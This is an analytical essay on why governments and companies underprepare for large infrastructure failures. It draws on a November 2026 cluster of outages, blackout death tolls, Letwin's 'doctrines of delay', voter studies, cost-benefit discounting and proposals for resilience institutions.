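Failures hit several large American organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press.

- Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. The company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer.
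- A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- JPMorgan Chase attributed delayed payments on 16 November to a software bug. United Airlines had a separate outage the same day.
- Apple blamed an internal update for its outage on 17 November. Marriott had trouble with sign-ins, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information.

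The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues report an indirect connection with AI. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations are rushing to install the fixes, which can cause faults. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that systems at the NSA had failed to restart after such fixes, but the agency described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

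Independent events often cluster by chance. Suppose newsworthy outages happen independently at an average rate of two a week. The chance of five or more in any week is about 5%, so there is a 94% chance of at least one such week in a year. Reporting can also make a cluster look larger, because journalists pay more attention to the next failure after a dramatic one. Marriott's sign-in problems might have received little notice in a quieter month.

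A rush to install repairs could still make clusters more common without any outage causing another. If the average were one outage a week, the chance of five or more in a week would be about 0.4%. Doubling the average would make such a week about 14 times as likely. Showing that the November outages had a common cause would require more specific evidence, such as the same faulty file on all the failed machines, which investigators found in the CrowdStrike case.

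### From one day to five

The blackouts in Lancaster and Iberia confirm that a power failure disrupts telephones, payments and care within hours. But neither these blackouts nor the other cases above caused a long national collapse with mass deaths.

Crudely scaling up Spain's 167 extra deaths from 16 hours to five days, and to the population of Great Britain, gives about 1,700 deaths, with a range of roughly 300 to 3,100. That is far below Letwin's many thousands. But deaths would probably not rise in simple proportion to time, because by the second day most batteries would be flat and many generators short of fuel. The weather in Iberia was also mild, whereas Letwin's blackout comes in midwinter. In February 2021, when millions of Texans lost power during several days of severe cold, the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from hypothermia.

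The closest real comparison to the death toll in Letwin's scenario comes from Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and some places had no power for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths over about the next five months, in a population of about 3.3 million. The hurricane also wrecked homes, roads and hospitals, so the blackout cannot account for all the deaths. Letwin's scenario involves little physical destruction but five winter days without power or communications, which puts it somewhere between Iberia and Puerto Rico.

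## Why governments and companies prepare too little

No official manual sets out Letwin's five "doctrines of delay", but he says that anyone who talks to ministers or officials in almost any country will soon hear them. Each stems from an incentive that would affect a sensible minister as much as a foolish one.

### The five doctrines

"The more pressing question" is about ministers' time. They have more to do than they can manage, so their staff filter out whatever is not a priority that day. A danger that almost certainly will not arrive this week ranks below one that already has, and next week there will be another urgent problem. Letwin believes this undid one of his reforms. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, he and the Cabinet Secretary set up a team of about three officials to watch for diseases that might reach Britain, which warned of Zika. He told the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk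 Planning Committee that he did not know for certain but strongly suspected that the government had later moved the officials to no-deal Brexit planning.

"The reality of certainty" is officials' preference for problems they can see over those they would have to imagine. Letwin, quoted by Williams, writes that the system gives senior officials the disasters that are certain and leaves the possible ones to "people in some basement or backroom". For example, in the Commons Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee's *Coronavirus* (2020), Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, recalled that flooding received enormous attention. It was much harder to persuade policymakers to invest against drought, to which Britain is also vulnerable.

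Letwin considers "the invisible benefit" in many ways the most powerful obstacle to preparation. People don't see the disasters a government prevents, so they don't thank it for preventing them. Equipment bought for an emergency that never happens looks like waste. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the press and the MPs who examine public spending would ask why a department had held a stockpile for 15 years without using it, and that at that point £50 and £50 billion "all sound the same".

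Precautions against a disaster may fail, and if they do, the public blames the minister who took on the job and spares the colleague who avoided it. A minister who halves the chance of a disaster gets no credit if it never happens and is blamed if it happens anyway. Leaving the problem alone would have been safer for the minister's career.

Letwin regards "the riper time" as a speciality of experienced officials, who agree that a precaution has merit but advise that there will be time for it later. This can be good advice, for example when equipment is getting cheaper. But an option can disappear during the wait, as the analogue telephone network will when it closes.

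These are one former minister's observations, and he gives no figures for how often each doctrine determines a decision. The claim about voters is easier to test because it can be checked against election records.

### Do voters ignore prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how the vote in each of more than 3,000 American counties changed as disaster spending there changed, across five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster. Doubling relief raised its share of the vote by about half a percentage point. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, brought no detectable gain.

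Politicians therefore had little electoral reason to prepare. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Their estimate comes from disasters such as floods and storms, which happen somewhere in the country every year, so it is weak evidence of the return on preparing for a national network collapse.

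Voters may have failed to reward preparedness because they do not value it or because they did not know it happened, and researchers cannot tell which from election results alone. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. They explained the difference between prevention and relief and warned that more spending might mean higher taxes. When asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents rewarded imaginary governors more for spending on prevention than on relief. The researchers also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

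This was not a replication of the earlier study, which measured votes for presidents, not opinions. People answering a survey also don't have to pay for what they say they want. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief, so they may not have weighed the expense very carefully.

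Both results make sense if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. Survey respondents learn what a governor has done, whereas a new flood barrier may never make the news. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of the research by Anderson and colleagues, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which concluded that people oppose this spending because they lack information about its benefits. Letwin's third doctrine therefore fits how Americans vote, but the cause may be ignorance, which a government can address. None of these studies tested British voters.

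### Who should pay?

Letwin gave satellite positioning and timing as an example of neglect inside government. In June 2021 he told the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that officials had written a strategy for these systems and that people widely accepted how critical they were. But he said there was "an almighty row", because no ministry had a budget for the work and none wanted responsibility for it. Letwin had been out of office for five years and was repeating what he had heard. In October 2023 the government published a policy framework that gave the work to a new office in the science ministry.

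In this dispute, every department would benefit from a back-up source of time whichever one paid for it, so each did best if another paid. The five doctrines do not fully explain the dispute, since nobody in Letwin's account denied the danger or asked to wait.

Companies face a similar problem. Letwin told the committee that people in the private sector are more aware of the need for insurance, but face financial pressures and often lack the civil service's resources for planning. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal gave a fuller explanation in *Interdependent Security* (2003). A company benefits less from its own security measures when other companies neglect theirs. For example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

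Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a failure that would destroy its £100 million business. A precaution that removes this chance is worth £10 million. But if other companies are unprotected, and there is a 40% chance that their failures will destroy the business anyway, the precaution helps only in the remaining 60% of cases, so it is worth £6 million. If it costs £8 million, the company will buy it if the others do, but not otherwise. When none of them buys it, each saves £8 million but faces a 46% chance of losing £100 million.

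The model fits precautions that stop one company's trouble from spreading, such as security on a shared computer network. It fits generators less well, because a generator is most useful when somebody else has failed. Even so, a shop with its own electricity gains little if its suppliers and the card network have stopped working.

O'Donnell's answer is regulation. He told the committee that energy companies would make most of the investment in resilient energy supplies, but only if the rules rewarded it. He also wanted the law to require every operator of critical infrastructure to publish an audited plan for keeping its business going. A rule that binds every company would solve the problem in the example, since no company would have to act alone. Customers would still pay through their bills, and an auditor might approve a plan that did not work. For example, the Londoners who had generators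 but no way to call an engineer would probably have passed a check for generators.

### Does cost-benefit analysis hide rare disasters?

Letwin also blames the way governments assess risk. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that treasuries and economists around the world are "fixated with discount rates and probabilities". A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. In his view, a low probability and a high discount rate together make an enormous disaster look too small to worry about.

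Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on precautions against an unlikely disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a network collapse would cost £100 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, so the average loss is £500 million a year. At a discount rate of 3.5%, which the British Treasury has long recommended, preventing that loss in every future year is worth about £14 billion today (£0.5 billion ÷ 0.035). The analysis would therefore justify spending up to that amount on a precaution that reliably prevented the collapse, or up to £1.4 billion on one that cut the damage by a tenth.

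A disaster with a steady 0.5% yearly chance is as likely this year as in any other, but people often call it a "one-in-200-year event". A careless analyst who took that phrase to mean that the disaster was 200 years away would discount the £100 billion over two centuries and value prevention at about £100 million, less than 1% of the correct figure. Letwin similarly described to the inquiry an event that "is likely to occur a long time away".

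His objection is stronger when nobody knows the probability. Complete prevention would be worth £1.4 billion if the yearly chance in the example were 0.05%, and £57 billion if it were 2%. A £10 million precaution that cut the damage by a tenth would be worth its cost at either probability. A £1 billion precaution with the same effect would be worth its cost at 0.5% but not at 0.05%. No country has a long enough record of national network collapses to show which probability is right.

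O'Donnell told the Lords committee that the Treasury is also reluctant because governments do not normally buy insurance, as they are large enough to pool their own risks. Pooling works for school fires, because few schools burn down in any one year, but it works poorly for a national blackout, which affects every school, hospital and business on the same day.

In the invented case, a minister who stays in post for two years faces only about a 1% chance of the collapse in that time (1 − 0.995²). The minister has to find the money now, but if the disaster comes, a successor will almost certainly be the one to face it. Short tenure therefore explains more of the neglect than discounting does. It also limits what officials learn. Letwin told the inquiry that an official who stays for 18 months may spend six of them arranging training and another six receiving it. By the end of his five years,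 he kept meeting officials who knew less than he did.

Longer terms for ministers would not be enough by themselves. Letwin found the Ministry of Defence willing to discuss unlikely dangers at any time, although defence ministers are also replaced regularly. The armed forces have permanent staff whose job is to train for events that may never happen. Civil departments have few such people, and tend to move them to other work when something urgent comes up.

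### Planning from the worst case

In *Apocalypse How?*, Letwin thinks officials' habit of considering probabilities before acting has damaged planning for fallbacks. He would therefore have only one of two teams use probability. The "green" team would use it to choose which attacks to defend the networks against, since it cannot afford to stop them all. The "red" team would plan for failure from worst cases alone, "without worrying in the least" about how likely they are. It would work out what would go wrong and how people would live through it, then look for ways to improve the outcome.

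The red team would still have to ration money. Suppose two fallbacks cost the same and would each save the same number of lives if needed, but one is for an event ten times as likely. The team should buy that one first, but Letwin's rule gives no reason to do so.

Letwin gave a partial answer in his testimony to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He said that there are between five and ten major kinds of emergency if planners group them by impact rather than cause, and that most of the important precautions against them are cheap. Grouping helps because planners then need only the combined chance of a blackout from any cause. They may not need even that to justify buying a cheap radio, but they do need it for a large purchase, such as the £1 billion that Ofcom estimated it would cost to keep emergency calls available during a four-hour power cut.

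The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, criticised Britain's pandemic planning for relying on a single scenario, influenza, and for focusing on coping with the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. The inquiry's lawyer had already suggested to Letwin that planning for a worst case of 820,000 deaths may have stopped officials asking how to keep the number lower.

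Letwin replied that planners who thought about impacts would have seen that any dangerous virus requires testing, tracing, protective equipment and vaccines. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, told the Commons Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee that planners for influenza do not normally bother with testing, so Britain had no test and trace system ready. Her evidence counts against Letwin's reply. The usefulness of testing depends partly on how a disease spreads, so planners cannot ignore causes completely. The inquiry's criticism applies less to a red team that works through several worst cases, as Letwin proposes, than to one that settles on a single case.

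### Letwin's own record

Letwin regrets not reviewing pandemic influenza himself. It ranked high on the government's risk register for both likelihood and impact. He had suggested starting with it, but officials' assurances persuaded him to leave it to a junior minister, Chloe Smith. A January 2012 briefing for her described the use of influenza plans for other diseases as "good". A year later, an official note recorded a question about whether the stockpiles would protect people against non-influenza pandemics. Letwin accepted at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he would have seen both papers. He said he should have asked whether a tiny amount of money could prepare the country for a less likely disease.

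His five doctrines do not explain this mistake. The chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer were focused on pandemic influenza, and a national exercise was planned. Letwin assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem, which his own book warns against doing. Governments can neglect a danger because they trust a plan that nobody has properly questioned. Spending more on the same plan would not have helped in this case.

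Williams makes a broader charge, that Letwin's governments may have weakened critical networks. Besides Huawei, he points to foreign ownership of British industries, but he does not show that either caused a failure. Beckett gave the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee a firmer example of short-sighted spending from those years. The government that took office in 2010 cut the flood defence budget early on, although the country had just had major floods. Letwin confirmed the cut and said ministers put more money in after floods had spoiled a couple of Christmases. His government therefore behaved much as his doctrines would predict, and the book would be stronger if it had examined that record.

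### Who should be in charge?

Letwin has changed his mind about how to overcome these incentives. In December 2020 he asked MPs for an outside body with its funding set in law. Mark Sedwill, who had recently stepped down as Cabinet Secretary, saw a case for one but told the Commons Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee that choices about money belong in the mainstream of government. In June 2021 Letwin still favoured an outside body and dismissed the idea of a resilience minister. By 2023 the government had promised a head of resilience and yearly statements to Parliament, but Letwin asked for more in his witness statement. He now wanted a full-time cabinet minister, who would have a personal reason to win arguments over resilience, working with an official equal in rank to the National Security Adviser. The National Resilience Institute would question their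 work from outside, with access to secret papers. In 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended an independent statutory body. By 2025 Britain had a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office and a national academy for training, but no such institute, and resilience was still only part of a cabinet minister's job.
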